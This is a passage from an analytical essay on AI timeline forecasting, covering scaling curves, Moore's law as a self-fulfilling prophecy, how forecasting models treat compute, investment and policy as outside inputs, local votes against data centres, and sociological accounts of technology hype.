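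A forecast of progress by a certain date needs both the curve relating loss to compute and the curve of compute over time. The 2020 formula implies that loss falls by about 7% a year if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and by about 3% if companies only double their compute each year. If they stop increasing it, the same formula predicts no further fall.

Growth in compute depends on efficiency as well as money. Lu points out that better chips, less precise arithmetic and more efficient software let developers get more computation from the same electricity, and argues that scaling cannot continue without such gains because its returns diminish. He cites an estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. People choose to fund the research behind these gains, but its success depends partly on what is technically possible.

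Public discussion often confuses the growth of compute over time with the scaling curve, which relates a model's loss to the compute used. Compute has grown exponentially, but the loss curve flattens as compute increases. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes an industry that trusts in exponential growth and is guided by scaling laws, as though scaling laws were an example of exponential growth.

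In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that developers can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting steady, predictable improvements. The published formulas support a version of this for loss, within the range that researchers have tested. They do not support "arbitrary", since Kaplan and colleagues expected their own trend to break and Hoffmann and colleagues included a minimum loss in their formula. If intelligence does grow with the logarithm of spending, each equal gain also costs a constant multiple of the one before. In his third observation, Altman says that equal steps in intelligence bring far more than equal steps in economic value, and he therefore sees no reason for "exponentially increasing investment" to stop soon. Measurements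 of loss could not confirm that economic claim.

MacKenzie also discusses the word "logarithm" at length. He sees two motives for continuing to scale up models despite diminishing returns. Companies may expect the best model to take most of the market, even if it is only slightly better, or they may hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI. The rest of society shares the burden. One gas-fired power station being built in Pennsylvania to serve data centres will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand.

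### Moore's law

Moore's law is the usual precedent for calling scaling self-fulfilling. It describes growth over time, so it resembles the compute curve. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of making the chip, but also makes a defect that ruins it more likely. Moore's graph, which had five points, showed that the number of components that minimized this cost had doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years and the number to reach 65,000 by 1975. Mollick (2006) calls this forecast quite accurate in *Establishing Moore's Law*.

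Mollick shows that Moore's law gained some of its later reputation partly because it was revised. Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975, and journalists later changed it to 18 months. Mollick's data for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s give about 26 months. Moore's graph also omitted the years 1965 to 1968, because no chip sold then came close to the limit he was plotting. In 1977 his colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without explaining the omission, which made the growth look unbroken.

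Historians disagree about how early Moore's law began to influence the industry. The Computer History Museum says that Moore's article started as an internal document meant to encourage customers to adopt advanced chips. Christophe Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it. These accounts may be compatible, since Moore could have used the law to sell chips without companies planning around it. But if Moore remembered correctly, belief in his first forecast did little to make it come true.

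The law became a schedule through technology roadmaps, in which the industry set out what each future generation of chips would require. Lécuyer says that Moore and his closest associates established the national roadmap and later the international one to set the direction and pace of innovation. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that roadmaps were needed because making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and the companies that supply the machines and materials cannot see one another's plans. A shared target lets each of them prepare for a future generation of chips. Moore came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

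Van Lente and Rip based their account of a self-fulfilling prophecy on this behaviour. Laboratories judged their progress against the law and worked harder when they risked falling behind, and governments subsidised companies to help them keep up. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), found a similar process in supercomputers, where designers generally expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie he had decided that the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. Better chips would make it four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5. The expectation also held designers back, because aiming higher meant more risk and cost than their managers would accept.

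Competition also enforced the pace. In Mollick's account, American companies tried to leap ahead around 1980 by using experimental techniques in their 64K memory chips, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Before Japanese companies entered the market, such delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips. This competitive pressure is close to the mechanism Dafoe proposes, and it can push a company to keep pace even if its managers have never heard of Moore's law.

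The historian Paul Ceruzzi drew a more deterministic lesson. In a 2005 article and again in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, he pointed out that chip density had grown at a nearly constant rate since the 1960s, unaffected by great political and cultural upheaval. He found this unnerving because historians of technology usually hold that political and social forces shape technical change. He suggested in the 2005 article that their theory might be an emperor with no clothes, though he later wrote that he did not believe this and had meant to provoke.

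A steady curve cannot establish whether the trend is a law, because an industry working to a schedule would also produce one. The steadiness does show that no single company or election had much influence on the pace. Mody accepts this and says that even the heads of chip companies are largely locked in, because they believe everyone else is.

The failures are more informative. In 1975 Moore and other insiders expected charge-coupled devices, a new type of memory, to be widely available by the end of the decade. The devices failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and chips fell short of the number of components he had forecast. Decades later Intel, which Moore had co-founded and which had promoted his law more than anyone, planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process around 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. In both cases the industry believed the forecast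 and spent money on it, but physical problems kept the predicted progress from arriving on time. MacKenzie had allowed for such cases in 1996, when he wrote that many widely held technological predictions prove false and that which patterns last depends partly on the material world.

### What belief can change

Critics who call AI scaling self-fulfilling argue that investors pay for more compute because they believe larger models will be better. Developers use the compute to train larger models, which turn out to have lower loss, and this result encourages more investment. Belief can bring about every step except the fall in loss. Two laboratories that train the same model on the same text in the same way will get the same loss, apart from small random differences, even if only one of them believes in scaling.

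Altman has described OpenAI's early conviction that neural networks would keep improving with scale as almost "religious". The company funded a series of larger models because of that conviction, and MacKenzie recounts that a team there then used data from those models to check whether it was justified. The measurements could have shown the gains running out but did not, and the published formulas gave other companies a better reason to invest than OpenAI's faith had.

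The same limit applies to future growth. Bengio and colleagues write that developers "are betting that computing power will remain important", and consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. Confident investors can pay for power stations, but they may find it harder to buy more human writing, since, as the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever puts it, "we have but one internet". One researcher MacKenzie interviewed thinks AI may soon produce useful training data itself, but that too depends on whether the data lower the loss.

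The charge of self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore right about the compute curve. Investors who expect scaling to work make models of a given size, and whatever abilities come with that size, arrive sooner. They can also improve the loss curve indirectly by paying for research such as the work on Chinchilla, although they cannot guarantee what it will find. If they lose confidence, growth in compute may stop suddenly even while the loss curve stays smooth. MacKenzie observes that diminishing returns alone would let an AI bubble deflate slowly, but that financial markets seldom work that way.

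The analogy with Moore's law is looser than it looks, even for compute. Chip makers had a roadmap with dates, and Hogan and colleagues think the case works so well because the companies understood their suppliers and competitors. Lu notes that AI has no single accepted pace for efficiency improvements. AI companies watch one another and hurry, but they have not agreed on how much compute a leading model should use in 2028.

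Belief also affects which technologies get a chance to improve. MacKenzie argued in 1996, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, that a technology with no clear initial advantage can become superior in practice because people adopt it and keep working on it. The scaling formulas mainly compare large and small versions of one design, the transformer, so they cannot show what developers would have achieved by spending the same money on carefully selected data or on the small, local models that Diaz and Madaio prefer.

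## Investment, compute and policy as outside inputs in timeline models

Anyone who builds a timeline model has to decide where its figures for compute come from. A variable is exogenous if the modeller feeds it in from outside, and endogenous if the model calculates it from other variables. In a farmer's model of next year's wheat harvest, rainfall is exogenous, since nothing on the farm affects it, and the harvest is endogenous. The area sown could be either. The farmer might enter 100 hectares, or make the area depend on the price of wheat, so that a poor harvest raises the price and leads to more planting.

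Growth in compute depends on decisions by investors, companies and governments. Critics object that a modeller who enters compute as a fixed series, and includes nothing about law, treats political choices as natural conditions. The series may still prove accurate, but readers cannot learn from such a model how a moratorium or a financial crash would change the forecast date, and they may not notice that the date assumes neither will happen.

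### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would be able to train "transformative AI", which she defined as having at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She used comparisons with biology, such as the human brain, to estimate how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that she then combined forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend to estimate when developers could obtain that much compute. Her median estimate was 2050.

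*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes Cotra's spending forecast and disputes several of her figures. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow, and spending would level off at 1% of GDP. This curve is exogenous, so neither impressive nor disappointing AI results change how much is invested. The curve never falls, so the model cannot represent a crash. A user who expects strict regulation can represent it only by lowering the willingness to spend or one of the other inputs. Cotra's date is when the compute becomes attainable, whether or not a government would let anybody use it.

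Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates part of the spending on AI instead of taking it all as an outside input. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the model, automation raises GDP, which lets developers spend more on training, and it also speeds up research on chips and software. With his best-guess settings, these effects shorten the transition from about 12 years to about five. Partly because of them, his median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors method gave with the same assumptions about how much compute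 AGI needs.

Davidson assumed how fast people increase their investment. In his model, automation can make the economy grow, but it cannot cause a strike, a new law or a panic among investors. His short list of limitations includes the absence of data as an input and the delay between developing AI and deploying it, but none of these reactions.

### GATE

Epoch AI went further in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy that calculates all investment internally. Investment pays for compute and research, which allow AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical benevolent planner divides output between consumption, compute, research and other capital to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

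In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, investment in the world's supply of compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. A later Epoch AI article says that the optimal choice in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, and calls this prediction dubious. Unlike real investors, the model's planner knows whether AI will repay the investment and has no competitors. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", and acknowledges that the model therefore cannot show how competition might hasten or delay the release of new AI.

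GATE has an optional setting for doubt, in which the planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation. All are identical at first, but in every one except the true one, automation stops at some level short of 100%. As AI passes each of these levels, the planner rules out another possibility. Doubt can therefore delay investment, but the planner's confidence in full automation never falls, and full automation always turns out to be possible. Epoch AI built the setting this way because it mainly wanted to study the economic effects of a transition to AGI. The setting cannot simulate a bubble, in which investors expect full automation and discover that they were wrong.

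In GATE, policy is an outside input set by the user. Users can cap the size of training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research, and compare the results. Epoch AI left rules that protect particular occupations, such as judges and lawyers, for a future version. In one setting, workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force permanently, but the number who leave does not affect policy in the model, for example through votes for a cap on training runs.

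### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, covers three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model calculates AI's effect on software research endogenously, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and experiments competing for limited compute. The leading company's compute and human workforce are exogenous, and the modellers enter a projected series for each. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, growth in both series slows over time.

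In this model, commercial success does not give the company more chips. The August 2026 version also predicts revenue, but uses it to estimate how close AI is to automating all coding. The model also leaves out AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which the modellers think makes its slowest scenarios too slow. It could represent a crash only if someone entered lower figures for compute over time.

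With Lifland's settings, the modellers' estimate for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best programmers at a leading company, was five years later in the new model than in the one behind *AI 2027*. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of the five years, and a smaller estimated boost from AI to early research accounted for about two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year to the end of 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group had finished this forecast early and put it straight into the scenario, and that adjusting the numbers a bit usually changed little else. The one-year shift from a modest change in compute and staff growth is consistent with his remark, but a collapse in spending would be a much larger change than any the group made.

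Until August 2026, readers could not tell what the forecasts assumed about politics. The AI Futures Project then admitted that its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, although some of the authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. It decided to make its future forecasts conditional on events going "as fast as is technically feasible". This is much clearer, but taken literally it does not quite describe the model, which uses a projection of the compute a company will probably have rather than the most it could build. Halstead also noted that nobody had updated this projection since December, and that he now expected companies to spend more. In April, when the group moved its median dates about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave reasons based on AI's performance and researchers' opinions, and listed no change to expected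 spending or law.

In August the group also began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute. It had developed this method for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion of the scenario, the agreement caps growth in the production of robots and compute at fourfold a year.

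The ten-year delay supports the critics, since it is twice as long as the shift the group got from rebuilding its model. But the group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the 2040 date does not reflect what it expects governments to do. Stating the political assumptions explicitly also lets readers dispute them. One commenter objected that the scenario has political leaders adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028 and never considers that the US government might take over the companies.

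### A date that depends on belief

Suppose AI will reach some milestone when developers have 1,000 times as much compute as they have at the start of 2027. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years this takes is

T = ln 1000 / ln g

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, *T* is 4.6 years and the milestone arrives in the summer of 2031. If it doubles each year, *T* is ten years and the milestone arrives at the end of 2036. The engineers' skill and the compute required are the same in both cases.

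Now let growth depend on *b*, the investors' confidence in a forecast that the milestone is near, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple assumption is

g = 2 × 2.25^b

Compute doubles each year if investors have no confidence and grows 4.5-fold if they have complete confidence. If their confidence, *b*, is one half, compute triples each year and the milestone takes 6.3 years. The date therefore depends on what investors believe. Someone who enters 4.5 as a fixed input has assumed, perhaps unintentionally, that investors will remain completely confident. If a forecast of 2031 would give investors complete confidence and a forecast of 2036 would give them none, whichever forecast they hear will come true.

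Investors could also believe the forecast for three years and then lose faith. Compute would grow 91-fold at the fast rate, and the remaining growth would take another three and a half years at the slow rate, so the milestone would arrive after about six and a half years. If they then stopped paying for additional compute altogether, the milestone would never arrive by this route.

The example exaggerates the effect of belief because it leaves out better algorithms, which reduce the compute that developers need, and lets investors turn money into compute immediately.

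### Lead times and slower growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger increases in compute take longer to arrange. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A very large data centre or power station takes two to three years, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a project and using what it produces.

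Uncertainty about returns makes this delay matter more. An investor who was sure of AI's value might pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Most investors would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next. As each expansion takes longer to build, they wait longer to find out whether it was profitable. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times it would not have one until about 2035.

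Epoch AI acknowledges that determined companies can build faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. Epoch AI's more recent data also show no slowdown. Its *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, and its *AI scaling* reported in June that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures are weak evidence against the argument, since companies will have ordered much of this capacity a year or more earlier, and the longest predicted delays apply to a scale nobody has reached.

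Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They reasoned that compute contributes twice, because developers use it both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. Under their assumptions it follows that

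growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant, so halving one rate halves the other. As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because AI has further to go to reach that standard, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

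The size of these delays depends on assumptions that give compute a large role. Whitfill and his co-authors treat compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out AI improving itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. They also started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, nearly six doublings from the three hours that AI reached at 80% reliability in May 2026. At the recent pace of four to four and a half months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2028, before a slowdown beginning that year could delay it much. Forecasts of later milestones still depend heavily on OpenAI's spending plan, which the company can change.

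### The votes against data centres

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* forecasts that compute will keep growing to 2030. It identifies "changes in societal coordination of AI development", including shifts in investor sentiment, as the most credible reasons the trend might break. If that is right, the inputs modellers most often treat as fixed are the ones most likely to depart from their assumptions.

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states to restrict construction. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). AI shares fell sharply two days later, and Reuters reported that investors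 feared, among other things, that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

A modeller can leave these votes out of a forecast for 2027 with little effect, because companies will mostly be using data centres that already exist or are nearly finished. The votes could matter a good deal to a forecast for the 2030s. In the example above, a single six-month delay to construction moves the milestone by at most six months. If opposition spreads and permanently reduces growth from 4.5 to 3.5 times a year, the milestone comes 11 months later, and at 2.5 times a year it comes almost three years later.

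The votes alone are unlikely to have so large an effect, because they are local and a company that loses in one town can try another state or country. But each move may delay the company, and several states could copy the restrictions. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, all of which come from the data centres themselves, so the faster companies build, the more people have a reason to object. Opposition is therefore partly endogenous. Neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled this reaction, and GATE and the AI Futures Model also omit it. Jedlička criticised scenarios in which nobody fights back for the same omission.

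### The case for fixed inputs

Modellers can reply that calculating an input within the model does not necessarily make it more realistic. GATE calculates investment this way and gets $25 trillion, whereas extrapolating past spending would have come far closer to what companies did. To include public opposition, a modeller would need to know how many protests a gigawatt of new data centres causes and how much construction each protest prevents. Nobody has measured either, and guesses about them would be hard to find in the model's equations, whereas anyone can inspect and replace a fixed series for compute. Whitfill and his co-authors released a website where users can enter their own compute series.

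A conditional result is also legitimate. A doctor who explains how a disease will progress without treatment is not predicting that the patient will refuse it. The AI Futures Project assumes no slowdown because it considers its forecasts more informative that way than if it tried to guess how much governments will intervene. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out UK policy interventions so that officials can test possible policies against its five futures.

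I find this reply convincing when the condition is as prominent as the date and the reader is the person who will decide whether the condition holds. A legislator choosing whether to restrict data centres gains little from a forecaster's guess about how the vote will go. A pension fund or a town planning its power supply has no control over national law, so it needs a forecast that includes the chance of regulation or a crash. Even the British government, which can leave its own decisions out of its scenarios, has to estimate what the American and Chinese governments will do.

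## Hype and how promises become obligations

Most timeline models take spending on AI as given. Sociologists of expectations try to explain that spending, and much of their explanation concerns promises that nobody can yet verify.

### What counts as hype

Hype goes beyond what the evidence supports, whereas an expectation is any belief about the future and may be well founded. A forecast adds a date or a probability to an expectation, and becomes hype only if someone uses it to promise more than the evidence warrants. Hype also differs from lying, because the promoter may believe the claim, and from honest error, in which the speaker weighs the evidence fairly but turns out to be wrong.

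Suppose a robot folds half the shirts in a company's tests and has improved by 20 percentage points a year. An engineer who expects it to reach 90% in two years is making a forecast, which will be an honest error if progress stalls. A chief executive who tells investors that the robot will run entire laundries by then is engaging in hype if the claim is sincere, but lying if the executive has seen tests that rule it out. The sincere claim would still have been hype when it was made, even if the robot unexpectedly succeeded.

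Scholars disagree about the role of intent in hype. *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) calls hype "a deliberate project" that often benefits elites. But intent is hard to prove, and a sincere enthusiast can mislead investors as badly as a cynic. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) puts more weight on timing. Attention and confidence rise and then fall, and promoters urge people to act before the opportunity passes. It adds that the word "hype" guides action as well as describing a situation, because it suggests that people are reacting inappropriately.

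### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known account of hype is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. On this curve, expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover to a "plateau of productivity". Pollock and Williams interviewed Fenn for their book *After Hype* (2026), whose chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* recounts that she first meant the curve as a warning to buyers. Gartner's clients later saw the trough as a good time to invest.

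STS scholars doubt that most technologies follow this path. Bareis and colleagues say the curve lacks empirical validation and has little theory behind it, and cite the STS scholar Arie Rip, who called it a "folk theory". Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not consistently match the model. A writer quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. He thinks people believe in it because they remember the technologies that were overhyped and later succeeded.

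Hype also varies between countries, which a single curve for each technology cannot explain. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes Ulrike Felt's study of press coverage of high-temperature superconductors in four countries between 1987 and 1989. Although researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich had made an important discovery in 1986, Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers mostly reported technical details. American newspapers wrote about a race with Japan and a technological dream. Felt attributed the difference partly to funding, because American universities depended on public money and believed they needed the public's support.

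The sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly objects that the hype cycle curve makes disappointment look natural. A company that has missed its targets can point to the curve's trough and say that recovery comes next. Pollock and Williams reply that critics who focus on the curve's inaccuracy overlook its influence on managers, who use it to decide when to buy.

### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology*, Harro van Lente (1993) proposed a mechanism rather than a curve. His central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. One of his cases was membrane technology, which uses thin barriers to filter liquids and gases.

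The process starts when researchers promise that membranes will be useful. Nobody has to respond at this stage. If funders and company boards accept the promise, they put membranes on their agenda, with a budget, a research programme and perhaps a conference. The researchers gain money and some time to work without showing results. In return they take on targets, and must now deliver what they had offered as a possibility.

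Rivals now come under pressure too. The engineers van Lente met wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far Californian companies had got, and they talked of missing the boat. When rivals started their own programmes, other companies took these as further proof that the field was real. One interviewee counted van Lente's research as proof, because if a university was studying its history, "membrane technology must be something to take into account". Funders eventually compare the results with the promise, and then renew, revise or withdraw their support.

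A company can feel obliged to respond to a promise it doubts. Suppose it gives membranes a 10% chance of success. Without a research programme, which would cost €5 million, it would lose €100 million if membranes succeeded. The expected loss is €10 million, so the programme is worth paying for even though the money will probably be wasted. Van Lente explains why companies chase an advantage that may never exist, whereas Dafoe's mechanism concerns technologies that give rivals a real advantage.

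When a promise becomes an obligation, it can also trap the people who made it. Bareis and colleagues warn that organisations committed to bold claims find it hard to acknowledge "uncomfortable knowledge" about their own projects.

Audétat finds that the mechanism doesn't always work. Some projects deliver results and still lose their funding, because investors find them unattractive or established companies feel threatened. Others miss their promised breakthroughs and keep receiving money, as if they could postpone the obligation for ever. He suspects that popularity explains much of the difference, since funders find it hard to ignore a widely discussed promise. Van Lente's interviews can show how engineers justified their decisions, but not what they would have done if nobody had made the promise.

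### AI's earlier promises

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) identifies two earlier periods that people remember as AI hype, from 1960 to 1975 and from 1980 to 1990. He argues that funders had little interest in artificial brains and wanted industrial or military applications. Researchers had promised machines that think, but they eventually had to produce something useful. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and British support for it shrank.

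The next round shows how a promise can put pressure on rivals. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. In 1983, before anyone knew whether the Japanese machines would work, Britain set up the Alvey programme and the United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative, both partly in response. The Japanese project missed its most ambitious aims, and enthusiasm for AI had faded in all three countries by the early 1990s.

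AI researchers call periods of lost confidence "AI winters". Galanos thinks the term is misleading because AI is a collection of technologies, many of which kept improving during the supposed winters, and because comparing these periods to a season implies that another collapse is bound to come. He argues that hype often moves from one social group to another, or continues under a new name, when it seems to have faded.

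Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many admitted they had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. This supports the view that some hype is deliberate, although the group is too small to show how common the practice is.

### Fictional expectations and the certainty trough

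The economic sociologist Jens Beckert explains why experienced investors act on promises they cannot verify. A company planning a power station that will run for 30 years has no data on the electricity market of 2055, so it has to imagine that market and act as if the picture were true. Beckert calls such pictures "fictional expectations". Belsunces Gonçalves explains in *Sociotechnical Fictions* that these expectations help people coordinate their decisions, and so can help bring about the future they describe.

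"Fictional" here means that nobody can yet know whether the expectation is true, not that it is false. Every long-term investment, even a prudent one, depends on fictional expectations, so the concept helps explain how people invest, but critics cannot use it to identify which promises are hype. It also applies much better to a vision of 2060 than to an estimate of next year's METR time horizon, for which forecasters have years of measurements.

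In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to the work. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them and had doubts. Programme managers and others who relied on the figures were much more certain. People who opposed the programme or favoured a rival weapon also had doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

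Galanos's account of the 2010s partly fits this pattern. He found that few AI specialists took part in the public debate, while influential people with no technical expertise presented AI as a utopia or a nightmare. But the certainty trough describes only who is confident, and those people may be nearly right, as company leaders were in Todd's comparison of past forecasts.

### Deep hype

Van Lente's mechanism depends on somebody eventually checking the results. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI, his example of "deep hype", has largely escaped this check. Researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so there is no agreed event to wait for. Its promoters say it is close enough to need money now but too distant for anyone to say yet that they have failed. Investors therefore never reach the disappointment that ends ordinary hype.

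He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival. The uncertainty about money led to an odd definition of AGI. According to press reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would have arrived when it generated at least $100 billion in profits, which could be verified but would be little guide to what the AI could do.

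Some of the predictions he collects support his argument better than others. In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is mid-2038. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, a prediction that almost no outcome could contradict. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a more specific forecast in 2011, giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That date is now close, although a single outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast.

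The theory poorly fits forecasts that have resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. The LEAP survey set such rules for AGI, though the final decision depends on the panel's own opinion. Its question about METR's time horizon needed only a measurement to resolve. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can also be checked soon, provided nobody slows development.

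Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that forecasters keep changing their dates. Some promoters do postpone a promise each time its date arrives. The AI Futures Project, however, has moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons, so readers can judge whether new evidence justified each change. He could also say that investors respond to Altman's vague promises and ignore the careful forecasts. If so, deep hype describes some of the rhetoric that raises money for AGI well, but not AI forecasting in general.

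### Criti-hype and decoys

Critics can spread hype too. In a 2021 essay the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but presents the results as harmful instead of beneficial. For example, if a company claims that its software will replace every lawyer by 2030, a critic who warns of mass unemployment among lawyers repeats the claim without asking whether the software can do the job. According to Bareis and colleagues, Vinsel regards criti-hype as an academic business model, in which frightening claims about technology help scholars win attention and money.

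Audétat gives the older example of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in 1923 that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950. His friend Aldous Huxley mocked such promises in *Brave New World* (1932), and Audétat credits the novel with making Haldane's vision famous. Audétat also recalls a Swiss pupil of about 16 who had fully accepted the technology industry's promise. The boy told him in 2017 that robots would soon do everything, so what he was learning at school would be useless.

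Belsunces Gonçalves applies the idea to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. He calls these "wishful worries", a phrase he takes from the historian David Brock, and argues that imagined threats draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology ethics. Bareis and colleagues cite an opposing view from Armin Grunwald, a scholar of technology assessment, who argued that public debate about far-off visions lets citizens influence them, and that this can justify the risk of distraction.

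Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, extend the argument to much of the debate about AI. They define a "decoy" as a topic that draws critics' attention away from the network of companies, investors and officials who are gaining power through AI. Nobody has to plan a decoy, and many come from well-meaning critics. They describe five:

- Ontology: people argue about what AI really is, while companies use the vagueness to attract money.
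- Inevitability: people argue about when AGI will come, and promoters can move the date without giving up the story.
- Disruption: people argue about which jobs AI will replace, while employers use it as a pretext for ordinary restructuring.
- Safety: people argue about technical risks and human extinction, which lets AI companies present themselves as the proper guardians.
- Regulation: people call for rules on AI products, and established companies help to write rules that protect them from new competitors.

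On this account, even opponents help sustain the idea that AI is inevitable. When officials invite residents to help design an AI system so that it will be less biased, the residents discuss how to use it rather than whether to build it. Vertesi and colleagues would prefer scholars to study who finances AI, who sits on company boards and who controls the chips and data centres. They suggest stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

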